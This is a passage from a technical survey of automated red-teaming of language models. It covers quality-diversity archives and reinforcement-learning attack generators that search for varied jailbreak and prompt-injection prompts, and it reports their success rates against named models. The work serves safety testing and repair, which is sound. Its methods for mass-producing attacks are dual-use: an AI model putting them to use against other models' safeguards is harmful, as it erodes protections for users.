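QD-score = the sum of the scores of all occupants.

A prompt can fill a cell without causing a failure. If only scores above 0.5 count as failures, the finished archive has 50 per cent coverage but a failure in just one of its four cells. The QD-score reflects quality, but its maximum is the number of cells, so scores from different grids are not comparable. It is also the same for four weak prompts scoring 0.25 each as for one perfect attack.

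### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attack prompts. Its grid had ten risk categories, such as self-harm and criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Meta's Llama 2 70B was both the mutator, which rewrites prompts, and the judge.

Unlike standard MAP-Elites, the program chooses a child's cell before generating the child. It favours cells whose current prompts score low. The mutator then rewrites the parent twice, once to change the risk category and once to change the style. Choosing the cell first keeps the mutator from producing too few prompts in some categories and removes the need for a classifier to sort the children, but no step checks that a child has the intended style.

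The program discards the child if its wording is too close to the parent's, as measured by BLEU. This filter doesn't compare the child with the rest of the archive, so two children of one parent can still be near-copies of each other.

The judge compares the target's reply to the child with its reply to the cell's occupant and picks the more unsafe one. The program repeats the comparison, swapping the order of the replies to cancel any preference for the first or second, and takes a majority vote. Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for comparing replies instead of scoring them. Language models' judgments match people's more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. And with scoring, once an occupant has the highest possible score, no child can beat it, even if the child draws a reply that is more unsafe in ways the scale doesn't capture.

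After 2,000 iterations, about 92 of the 100 prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and about 98 against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, according to GPT-4. All four models date from 2023 and 2024. These figures cover only the prompts the search kept, so they aren't comparable with success rates that count every prompt sent. GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers on 81 per cent of a sample, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other (83 per cent).

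Two simpler versions did worse against Llama 2 7B. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works in one cell therefore helps the program find attacks for other cells. But if a small rewrite turns an attack into one for a new cell, the two prompts may well exploit the same fault.

### Several prompts in each cell

Keeping one prompt per cell throws away other attacks that work. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Judging prompts in pairs would be slow with so many stored, since comparing 20 new prompts with 100 stored ones takes 2,000 comparisons. The judge therefore scores each new prompt separately, using the probability it assigns to the label "unsafe", which takes only 20 judgements.

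RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 prompts against Ministral 8B, while Rainbow Teaming collected 100. To compare success rates more fairly, Dang and colleagues also took only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. With starting prompts from one dataset, 95.6 per cent of these succeeded, compared with 54.4 per cent for Rainbow Teaming.

Part of that gap is unsurprising, because RainbowPlus could pick the best of about 100 prompts per cell. But RainbowPlus also beat Rainbow Teaming when the researchers took the prompt with the median score instead. Rainbow Teaming did much worse in this comparison than in its original study, possibly because the mutator had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

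The results provide little information about variety. Dang and colleagues found the two methods about equal on a measure based on shared words, but they calculated it for only one prompt per cell. The other 10,300 or so prompts could include many different attacks or mostly rewordings.

### Generators trained for different cells

Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus evolve prompts, whereas QDRT, the system in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trains attack generators to fill the grid. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 hazards and 11 styles. The main version has four generators, each covering some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns to each generator the styles it already produces most. QDRT divides the work by style because applying a known style to a new hazard is usually easier than applying a new style to a known hazard.

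At each step, the program asks a generator for an attack in a particular cell. The reward is

P(requested hazard) × P(requested style) × harm score,

where classifiers estimate all three numbers. If an attack has a harm score of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.8 for the hazard and 0.5 for the style, the reward is 0.36. If the generator repeats an attack that works equally well but has only a 0.05 probability of being in the requested style, the reward falls to 0.036. The program also stores successful attacks separately for each cell and trains on them again, so that common attacks don't crowd out rare ones.

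The main comparison included two other ways of training a generator. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that rewards harm, while GFlowNets aim to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: coverage, QD-score | Gemma 2 9B: coverage, QD-score | Qwen 2.5 7B: coverage, QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
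| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

QDRT's advantage over GFlowNets comes almost entirely from filling more cells. On Llama, the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells is 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets, and the averages are also close on the other two targets. Much of the extra coverage may come from naming the cell in the request. A generator that learned from examples to follow such requests, without reinforcement learning, reached 75 to 83 per cent coverage.

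The comparison favours QDRT because its reward uses the same hazards and styles as the final measure. When a different language model relabelled the styles, QDRT still came first on all three targets, so its lead is unlikely to come from the quirks of one model's labels. But the second model used the same list of styles, so this check doesn't test whether the list is good.

### Filled cells and separate failures

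An archive spreads its prompts only along the axes its designers chose. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) divides attacks by six strategies, six text encodings and seven kinds of harm, while Munshi and colleagues divided them by how indirect the prompt is and what authority it claims. Neither grid has an axis for the language of the prompt. If a model failed only when asked in Welsh, the Welsh prompt would compete with English ones for the same cell, and the archive wouldn't show that language was the cause.

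Filled cells also don't always represent separate failures. If a target complies with anything written as a scene from a play, that one fault could fill all ten role-play cells in Rainbow Teaming's grid. Conversely, if two unrelated faults both appear in role-play requests about fraud, a cell that holds one prompt will record only one of the faults.

Adding an axis to the grid can increase the number of filled cells without revealing any new faults. For example, if the grid divides prompts into six lengths, a tester could fill six cells by padding one attack with different amounts of harmless text. High coverage therefore shows that the search reached many combinations of the chosen features, but the number of underlying faults could be much smaller or larger than the number of filled cells.

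### Niches formed during the search

Shelar and Desell avoid a fixed grid in ToxSearch-S, which they introduced in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026). Their program groups prompts into "species" as it finds them. The distance between two prompts is

d = 0.7 · (1 − cos)/2 + 0.3 · ‖s − s′‖/√8,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings, and s and s′ each contain eight scores for the target's reply, such as toxicity. Google's Perspective API, a service that rates text, supplies these scores.

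The highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where five or more similar prompts can form a new species. The program keeps up to 25 prompts per species and merges two species if their leaders get too close. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving, the program stops using it so that the remaining queries go to other species.

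The second term should make species reflect the replies as well as the prompts, but it had little effect at the start. Among the 100 starting prompts, the median distance between the replies' scores was 0.022, which adds less than 0.01 to d. At that score distance, two prompts with a cosine above about 0.3 are close enough to share a species, so an early species can cover a fairly broad subject. The term may matter more once some attacks succeed and the replies begin to differ.

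In the first experiments, ToxSearch-S reached a toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) later gave every method the same budget of 1,000 scored prompts and found no significant difference in peak toxicity between ToxSearch-S, the version without species and RainbowPlus over seven runs each. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median. The first comparison had fixed the number of generations instead of the number of prompts, which may explain part of the difference in results.

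The results for diversity depended on the measure. Shelar and Desell compared the 50 most toxic prompts from each run. Those from RainbowPlus were significantly farther apart on average, while those from ToxSearch-S formed significantly more clusters. The clustering program, DBSCAN, needed at least three prompts close together to form a cluster. Fifty completely different prompts would therefore be very far apart on average but form no clusters, while 16 groups of three near-copies would form 16. ToxSearch-S's higher count could reflect a wider range of attacks, more repetition of each one, or both.

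### How the grouping rule changes the niches

Even when niches form automatically, someone must choose a distance measure and a grouping rule. In November 2026, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* compared two of each. One distance measure used embeddings, and the other used a model that estimates whether two prompts imply each other. One grouping rule compared each prompt with a species leader. The other, an incremental form of DBSCAN, linked neighbouring prompts, so two dissimilar prompts could share a species if a chain of similar prompts connected them.

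Each version had ten runs of 2,000 prompts. The score is the average for the 50 best prompts in a run, with OpenAI's moderation tool as the judge.

| Distance | Grouping rule | Median number of species | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Nearest leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Mutual implication | Nearest leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Mutual implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
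| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The version with only two species tied for the highest score, so many species aren't necessary for finding high-scoring attacks. The differences between grouping rules are within the range of chance, so the scores don't show which rule is better.

Having fewer species went with less variety among the strongest attacks. With embeddings and chains, 21 species had a best score above 0.9, and they covered 20 starting topics. With mutual implication and chains, 70 prompts outside any species scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single topic. Even with embeddings and chains, a typical run found only three species with a best score of at least 0.8.

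The number of species also depended on the computing setup. In the earlier study, running ToxSearch-S on four parallel workers instead of one produced significantly more species but did not reliably increase toxicity. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, species, diversity and topic coverage together.

### Evolving named strategies

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, keeps a fixed grid but makes the result easier to read. The program evolves a short description of an attack, which combines one or two named strategies with a text encoding and a persona, and templates turn this description into a prompt. When a mutation swaps one strategy for another, the new attack is still well formed and has a known label.

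The grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. With 30 prompts in each of 30 generations, the search sent about 900 prompts to most of the targets. When requests were encoded, GPT-4o mini complied with some hypothetical ones but refused direct ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with some direct ones. A developer can see such patterns on the map. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous reply. Its equal scores also kept the search from improving the stored prompts, because a new prompt can replace the one in its cell only by scoring higher.

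The archive filled only 36 of the 216 cells. Some of the others may have been impossible to fill, because a template, an encoding and a fixed request largely determine the prompt's length. Every prompt made the same vague harmful request, so the map doesn't show whether a weakness depends on the topic. The judge mainly looked for standard refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates that it misclassified about 12 per cent of replies.

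### Concentrating on one described failure

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a program that works in almost the opposite way. The tester describes one kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and SURF concentrates on the prompt features that tend to cause it. It looks for misplaced behaviour in ordinary conversations rather than ways around safety training.

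The features are short descriptions, such as "the query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from a large collection of training prompts. Each round, SURF draws up to five features for each of about 360 prompts and has a language model write prompts that fit them. A judge scores the replies from 0 to 100 for how badly they show the failure, and the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. The weight of feature a in the next round is

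w(a) = Σ sⱼ, summed over the stored prompts j that have feature a,

where sⱼ is the score of prompt j. Suppose the program has stored three prompts: a formal question about science scoring 90, a short formal question scoring 80, and another science question scoring 40. "Formal" then has a weight of 170, "science" 130 and "short" 80, so their chances of being the next feature drawn are 45, 34 and 21 per cent.

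This feedback narrows the search quickly, and nothing preserves less successful kinds of prompts. Murray and colleagues get variety by running about 15 searches in parallel, since separate searches tend to converge on different features. Each search usually takes 5 to 15 rounds, so 15 searches send 27,000 to 81,000 prompts to one target when testing for one failure.

For each target model and type of failure, the researchers examined 75 of the resulting prompts. All 75 prompts for GPT-5.1 and all 75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 made the model wrongly refuse, but only about one of the 75 for Claude Opus 4.5 did. Because the prompts were selected for causing failures, these figures don't measure how often the models fail in normal use.

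SURF's failures also persisted after rewording. In nine experiments, the researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version. Apart from one experiment on misplaced mathematics, average failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent and fell only slightly after rewording. This is good evidence that these particular failures occur across similar prompts rather than only with one exact wording, since the repeated replies separate the effect of wording from chance.

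### Archives and surrogates

None of these experiments compared an archive with surrogate-based selection on the same target and budget, but the two approaches have different costs.

| | Archive with a fixed grid | Surrogate-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | One for nearly every new prompt, and more as the grid grows | Only for prompts the surrogate considers worth testing |
| Human choices | Descriptors, categories, mutation instructions, judge | Embedding, kernel, pool of prompts, failure threshold, judge |
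| Result | A labelled grid of attacks | Scored prompts, which someone must usually still group and describe |

Rainbow Teaming used 2,000 iterations for 100 cells, or 20 per cell. At the same rate, a third descriptor with ten categories would raise the total to 20,000, the entire budget in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. A surrogate can avoid many of these queries, but only if nearby prompts have similar scores. An archive can sort its prompts without that similarity, but its mutations work best when variants of a successful attack are likely to succeed.

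The human choices in an archive are easier to inspect than an embedding. A developer can notice that a list of ten attack styles is missing one, but few people could tell which differences between attacks an embedding ignores. Some surrogate methods also give readable results; Zymet and colleagues, for instance, search over named requests and tactics.

A tester could use a surrogate to screen new prompts before sending them, and an archive to keep different attacks apart. The tester would then compare a new prompt's predicted score only with the score of the prompt already in its cell. A predicted score of 0.3 would justify a query if the existing prompt scored 0.1, but usually not if it scored 0.8. The tester might therefore still try an unfamiliar kind of attack with a low predicted score, provided that the grid had a cell for it.

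## Training attack generators that do not collapse onto one attack

Unlike an archive, which lists the attacks a search has found, a trained attack generator stores what it has learned in its weights and can write thousands of new probes on demand. But under ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator that maximizes reward writes the same prompt every time.

### Why the best generator writes one prompt

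Let p(x) be the probability that the generator writes probe x, and r(x) the reward for it. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

J(p) = Σ p(x) · r(x).

Let r* be the highest reward that any prompt earns. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

r* − J(p) = Σ p(x) · (r* − r(x)).

No term on the right can be negative, so J(p) reaches r* only if the generator never produces a prompt with a lower reward. If only one prompt earns r*, the generator that maximizes J(p) produces only that prompt.

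Suppose one prompt scores 0.95 and a hundred others score 0.90. The generator with the highest expected reward always writes the 0.95 prompt. A generator that samples in proportion to reward writes it with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 100 × 0.90), or about 1 per cent. The table also shows the effect of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with strength β, assuming the starting model writes all 101 prompts equally often.

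| Generator | Share of the best prompt | Average reward | Different prompts in 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward | 100% | 0.950 | 1 |
| Drift penalty, β = 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.950 | 1.5 |
| Drift penalty, β = 0.01 | 60% | 0.930 | 34 |
| Drift penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.901 | 64 |
| Samples in proportion to reward | 1.0% | 0.901 | 64 |

The maximising generator raises average reward by 0.05 but loses a hundred working attacks. A judge's errors can easily exceed 0.05, so the one remaining prompt may not be the most harmful.

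The usual training updates raise the probability of prompts that score above the generator's current average and lower the probability of the rest. Once the average passes 0.90, the other hundred attacks all score below it, so training suppresses them even though they work nearly as well.

### Paying for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, change the reward so that a repeated attack loses value. For a probe x, the generator earns

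r(x) − β · log(p(x)/q(x)) − λ · log p(x) + w₁B₁(x) + w₂B₂(x),

where q(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x. The second term is the drift penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which pays more for prompts that the generator seldom writes. B₁ is minus the Self-BLEU of x against every prompt written so far in training, and B₂ does the same with the cosine similarity of embeddings.

With the entropy bonus but no novelty terms, the best generator is

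p(x) ∝ q(x)^(β/(β + λ)) · exp(r(x)/(β + λ)).

The bonus therefore shrinks differences in reward and helps attacks that the starting model rarely writes. With λ equal to β, an attack that starts 50 times rarer than an equally good one ends up only about 7 times rarer. But the generator can get this bonus by varying its wording at random. The novelty terms, by contrast, change during training. They give a prompt less reward after the generator has written many like it, so settling on one attack lowers the reward.

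The generator in the experiments was the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It attacked another copy of GPT-2 and two models trained to follow instructions. When trained with the novelty terms, it caused at least as many toxic replies as when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its successful prompts were generally more varied. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increased variety much less than the novelty terms did, and no strength of drift penalty made the prompts both varied and successful. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording.

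The study measured variety with the same two kinds of similarity that it used in its reward. Its best-known result, 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Meta's Llama 2 chat model, is also doubtful, because all four examples in the main text look like mistakes by the judge. In one, the judge gave a 94 per cent probability of toxicity to a polite reply explaining that a language model can't become a doctor.

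*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on meaning and past prompts encourage variety at first but weaken as training continues. If the reward depends on average similarity to all past prompts, this could be because each prompt affects the average less as the history grows. Ten copies of a new attack make up 9 per cent of the history when added to 100 prompts, but only 0.1 per cent when added to 10,000. Late in training, the generator could therefore repeat a new attack for much longer before the reward falls.

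### How a novelty bonus differs from local penalisation

Both methods lower the value of prompts that resemble earlier ones, so a slightly weaker but different attack can rank higher. Local penalisation does this to a list of candidates, so once the program has chosen a prompt, a paraphrase of it may no longer rank high enough to be chosen.

A novelty bonus changes the generator's probabilities during training. An update makes a paraphrase of an earlier attack slightly less likely only after the generator has written it and earned a low reward. Because all prompts depend on the same weights, the update also affects prompts that the generator has never written. It may suppress a whole family of paraphrases, or a related attack that would have exposed a different fault.

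The novelty bonus avoids one weakness of local penalisation, which barely penalises copies of a probe whose predicted score is near the maximum. The bonus depends only on similarity, so copies of such a probe lose as much of it as copies of any other.

Adding the novelty bonus to the reward can make a harmless question score as well as an attack, or better. Suppose a reworded attack scores 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for novelty, while a harmless new question scores 0.05 and 0.95. The sums are equal, and if novelty counts double, the harmless question scores much higher. Hong and colleagues accept that someone has to tune the weights to keep novelty from outweighing harm. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.09 for the reworded attack and 0.05 for the harmless question, while a different attack scoring 0.7 on both would get 0.49.

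### Writing the goals first

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, multiply their rewards, and also split the task in two. A language model first writes many attack goals, each with a criterion for judging whether the target's reply meets it. It can invent the goals or extract them from a collection of requests that people have written. The generator then learns to write an attack for each goal. Its reward is

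success × closeness to a sample attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

In the multi-step version, the generator makes five attempts at each goal during training and receives its earlier ones as input. The first attempt gets a higher reward for staying close to a simple sample attack on that goal, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct. Later attempts get a higher reward for differing from the most similar earlier attempt. The researchers added the brevity term to the reward because the generator could make attacks look different by adding arbitrary text.

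Attempts at the same goal share a subject, which can hide differences in style. One version therefore removes the goal from each embedding φ(x) before comparing attempts:

φ_style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P,

where P projects an embedding onto the directions spanned by the sample attacks in the training batch. Suppose embeddings have four numbers, two for the goal and two for the style. The attack (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) has a cosine of 0.64 with (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), which has the same goal in a new style, and 0.36 with (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), which has a new goal in the old style. After the projection, the cosines are 0 and 1, so only the new style counts as different.

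The target was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The diversity score is based on the average cosine between attacks, and a higher score means the attacks are more varied.

| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
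| Goals and sample attacks, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with style projection | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Most of the added variety probably came from the sample attacks and the comparison with earlier attempts, rather than from the goals themselves. Success here means that a general moderation tool flagged the reply. Judged by the criterion for the assigned goal, only 15 per cent of attacks succeeded for the single-attempt version and 3 per cent for the versions with several attempts. The success reward averaged the two judgements, so an attack could earn half the maximum even if it was unrelated to its goal.

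This problem did not arise with indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or other outside text that the model reads. An attack's success there depended only on whether it met the goal's criterion. The trained generators succeeded 32 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for prompting alone, and their attacks were almost as diverse overall as those from prompting.

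### Rewarding new topics

A reward can also target topics directly, as in RedTopic, the system by Ding and colleagues. It combines harm and topic diversity with a harmonic mean,

H(a, b) = 2ab/(a + b).

If the harm score is 0.9 and the topic diversity score is 0.1, their harmonic mean is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The generator therefore gains little by raising only the higher score. RedTopic also starts each attack from an everyday text, such as a snippet from Reddit, and gives a higher reward if the target's reply is close in meaning to that text.

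The next table shows results against GPT-4o. CALM is the earlier generator that mostly wrote about assassins. The combined score is the total topic diversity of the successful probes divided by the number of probes sent.

| Generator | Success | Topic diversity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 83% | 1 | 0.88 |
| CALM with a topic reward | 52% | 4 | 1.88 |
| RedTopic | 24% | 14 | 3.23 |
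| RedTopic without the reward for staying close to the text | 62% | 3 | 1.72 |

Adding the topic reward to CALM, the cleanest test of the idea, more than tripled topic diversity but cut attack success by over a third. In RedTopic, removing the reward for staying close to the everyday texts eliminated most of the topic diversity. Ding and colleagues say that RedTopic finds 50 per cent more distinct topic-level vulnerabilities per 100 probes, but this figure refers to the combined score, which doesn't count separate faults.

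### Sampling in proportion to reward

Instead of adding terms to a reward and maximising the total, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, change what training aims for. (This is a different team from the one behind Bayesian red teaming.) They train the generator as a GFlowNet, which should write each prompt with probability R(x)/Z. Their reward is

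R(x) = h(x)^(1/β) · q(x)^(1/γ),

where h(x) is the judge's probability that the reply is harmful, averaged on a log scale over several replies, and q(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x. Z is the sum of R over all possible prompts. No program could compute this sum, so training has to estimate Z along with the generator's weights. It minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²,

which is zero for every prompt when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

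In the example with 101 prompts, if R is the score, Z is 90.95. A generator that always writes the best prompt has a loss of (4.51 + 0 + 0.05)², or 20.8, so training makes that prompt less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would leave that generator unchanged.

The aim guarantees variety only if β is large enough. If we ignore q, the best prompt's share is 1.7 per cent when β is 0.1 but 69 per cent when β is 0.01. If γ is 1, ordinary reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of β and a reward of log h(x) has the same ideal generator, so a GFlowNet's advantage has to come from how it explores. Lee and colleagues train the GFlowNet on prompts sampled at various temperatures and on stored prompts from earlier in training, so that it keeps returning to attacks it has already found.

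The factor q(x) can also dominate the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave two grammatical prompts almost the same harmfulness score, but their rewards differed by a factor of more than 10²⁴ because one prompt was far less likely under the starting model.

Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They collect the prompts from training that pass thresholds for harm and fluency, then train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. A prompt that scores 0.95 no longer counts for more than one that scores 0.90. In one experiment, this stage took two hours, after 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

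In another experiment, the researchers trained generators against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and sent the generated prompts to ten other models as well. The table shows the attack success rates against Gemma and two of the ten.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
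| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85.2% | 30.0% | 66.6% |

The generator trained with REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method, produced almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one of the ten models, Mistral, while the smoothed generator had some success against all ten.

Smoothing can only imitate attacks that the first stage found. *DiveR-CT* objects that matching probabilities to rewards gives a generator no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. If a generator has collapsed onto the 0.95 prompt and trains only on its own output, setting Z to 0.95 makes the loss zero, and the other hundred attacks have no effect on training.

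### Comparing prompts in pairs

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame poor estimates of Z for much of the instability and collapse in GFlowNet training. They remove Z by comparing two prompts at a time:

(log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))².

Z would be the same for both prompts, so it cancels. The generator only has to make a prompt with twice the reward twice as likely. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal generator stays the same, provided that it gives every possible prompt some probability. Language models technically meet this condition, but a collapsed generator may give other attacks so little probability that it never writes them. Comparing a prompt with its own copy also gives a loss of zero. The method therefore still depends on stored prompts to supply attacks that the generator has stopped writing.

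Two further changes deal with unreliable rewards. The program ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise from the judge or the target. It also replaces the factor q(x)^(1/γ) with a test for gibberish, which sets the reward to zero if the least likely tokens in a prompt are too improbable under the starting model. Otherwise the starting model's probabilities don't affect the reward, so the generator can produce prompts that the starting model would rarely produce.

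Each method sent 1,024 prompts to Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from 2024. Prompts counted as distinct attacks if their embeddings fell into different clusters.

| Method | Success | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

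Jailbreak-R1 is a larger generator that the researchers did not retrain for this target, and its low success rate limited the number of distinct attacks it found. Nearly all of its roughly 75 successes were distinct, whereas Stable-GFlowNet had about seven successes per cluster. The paper also mentions no smoothing stage for the ordinary GFlowNet, so the comparison may leave out the step that helped most in Lee and colleagues' work.

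The gibberish test made the largest difference, although the paper emphasizes Z. Adding the test to the ordinary GFlowNet raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Removing Z raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121. (The main comparison's 134 is an average over three runs.) The attacks also worked on some newer models. About half worked on gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

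As a baseline, the novelty bonus did badly against Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. It succeeded 69 per cent of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, but Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. In tests by Ding and colleagues, a generator trained with the bonus succeeded 82 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and varied its wording, but its topic diversity was only 1, the same as CALM's. Each team was testing its own competing method and may have tuned the bonus less carefully. The studies also measured different sets of prompts. Hong and colleagues counted every prompt written during training, while Lee and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues sampled from the finished generator. A generator that abandons each attack for the next could look varied over a whole run and still be narrow at the end. A tester who uses a novelty bonus should therefore keep the prompts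 from training as well as the final model.

### Penalising earlier generators

Another way to keep old attacks is to keep the generators that wrote them. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train several generators in turn, each with a penalty for writing what the earlier ones would write. A generator receives a reply y that the target should not give, and writes a prompt x to elicit it. Its reward is

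log P(y | x) − λ · log p_old(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the target gives the reply, and p_old is the average of all earlier generators. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the earlier generators are a million times less likely to write prompt B than prompt A. B then wins unless A makes the reply more than 1,000 times as likely, since 1,000 is the square root of a million.

Each round works as follows:

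1. Start from a model that has learned to guess prompts from replies.
2. Sample several prompts for each reply and compute their rewards.
3. Train the model to prefer the better prompt in each pair, and repeat from step 2.
4. Add the finished generator to the average, then begin the next round with the new penalty.

This is a form of Frank-Wolfe optimisation, which builds a solution by repeatedly mixing in the addition that would improve it fastest. Here the solution is the mixture of generators, and the objective rewards success and entropy. Unlike a novelty bonus, the penalty covers prompts that an earlier generator was likely to write but never did. A drift penalty keeps the new generator from writing gibberish, though one published example from the third round is full of misspellings.

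In a test on ordinary web text, the first generator mostly told the target to repeat the desired reply. The second supplied facts in a table, and the third wrote passages that led naturally into the reply. The researchers then tried 50 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Generator | Success, best of 25 prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 98% | 0.30 |
| Second round | 88% | 0.29 |
| Third round | 80% | 0.39 |
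| Fourth round | 86% | 0.55 |
| Mixture of all four | 98% | 2.08 |

The mixture matched the first generator's success with far higher entropy. But the program chose the most promising of 25 prompts for each request, so the success figures don't show how often a single prompt works. The researchers also note that their judge produces some false alarms.

Collapse can undermine the penalty. A generator that always uses the same wording gives even a close paraphrase very little probability, so the next generator can earn a high reward for that paraphrase. Li and colleagues dealt with this by using an early version of the generator for the penalty. Each round of the harmful-request experiment trained for 15 steps, but the penalty used the generator from the second step, which generally followed the same strategy as the final one with more varied wording.

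In a further test, the generators tried to make the target support common misconceptions. The first generator succeeded on 83.7 per cent of the questions, and combining three rounds raised this to 93 per cent. But the combination had 75 tries per question rather than 25, and the paper gives no result for 75 tries from the first generator alone. Rounds after the first few brought little improvement.

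### A generator for goals it has not seen

Researchers at Nvidia rely mainly on varied instructions. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, April 2026) describes a generator that takes any goal stated in plain language, including goals absent from its training. For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training instructions. In the best-performing setting, the generator, Qwen3 8B, earned a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for badly formatted output.

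Training raised the success rate of the version that did best in validation from 34 to 85 per cent on goals from training. On new goals, its success rate rose from 21 to 29 per cent, while another version reached 38 per cent. The best version in validation produced successful attacks that were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, so varied instructions limited the loss of diversity but did not prevent it.

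The researchers then added a reward for low average similarity to a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model had written. When the generator trained against another copy of Qwen3 8B, success on familiar goals fell slightly and success on new goals rose. The successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. When the generator trained for longer against Google's Gemma 3 12B, the same reward made training collapse, and success on familiar goals became very low. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may have played a large part in both.

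Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse, but the size of the rewards may have contributed. They give the reward for success in these runs as 0.2 instead of 1. If that is not a misprint, a failed attack would earn more than a successful one whenever its average similarity to the fixed set was lower by more than 0.2. Because the fixed set never grows, a generator could also move to one attack far from everything in the set and keep earning the full diversity reward for repeating it.

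## Using varied attacks to repair the model

After finding attacks that work, a developer usually repairs the model by safety training, fine-tuning it to refuse them or reply safely. If the attacks are all of one kind, the model may learn to resist only that kind. Repair can also help the search for new attacks, because the generator stops earning rewards for attacks the model now refuses.

### Repairing the target during the search

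Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, built a search around this second effect. Their attack generator is a GFlowNet, which samples prompts in proportion to reward. The targets were four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A run works as follows:

1. The generator writes attacks, the target replies, and a judge estimates the probability that each reply is harmful.
2. The program updates the generator and saves every attack that scores above a threshold.
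3. After 1,000 training steps, the program has the target write a refusal to each saved attack, then fine-tunes the target on these refusals.
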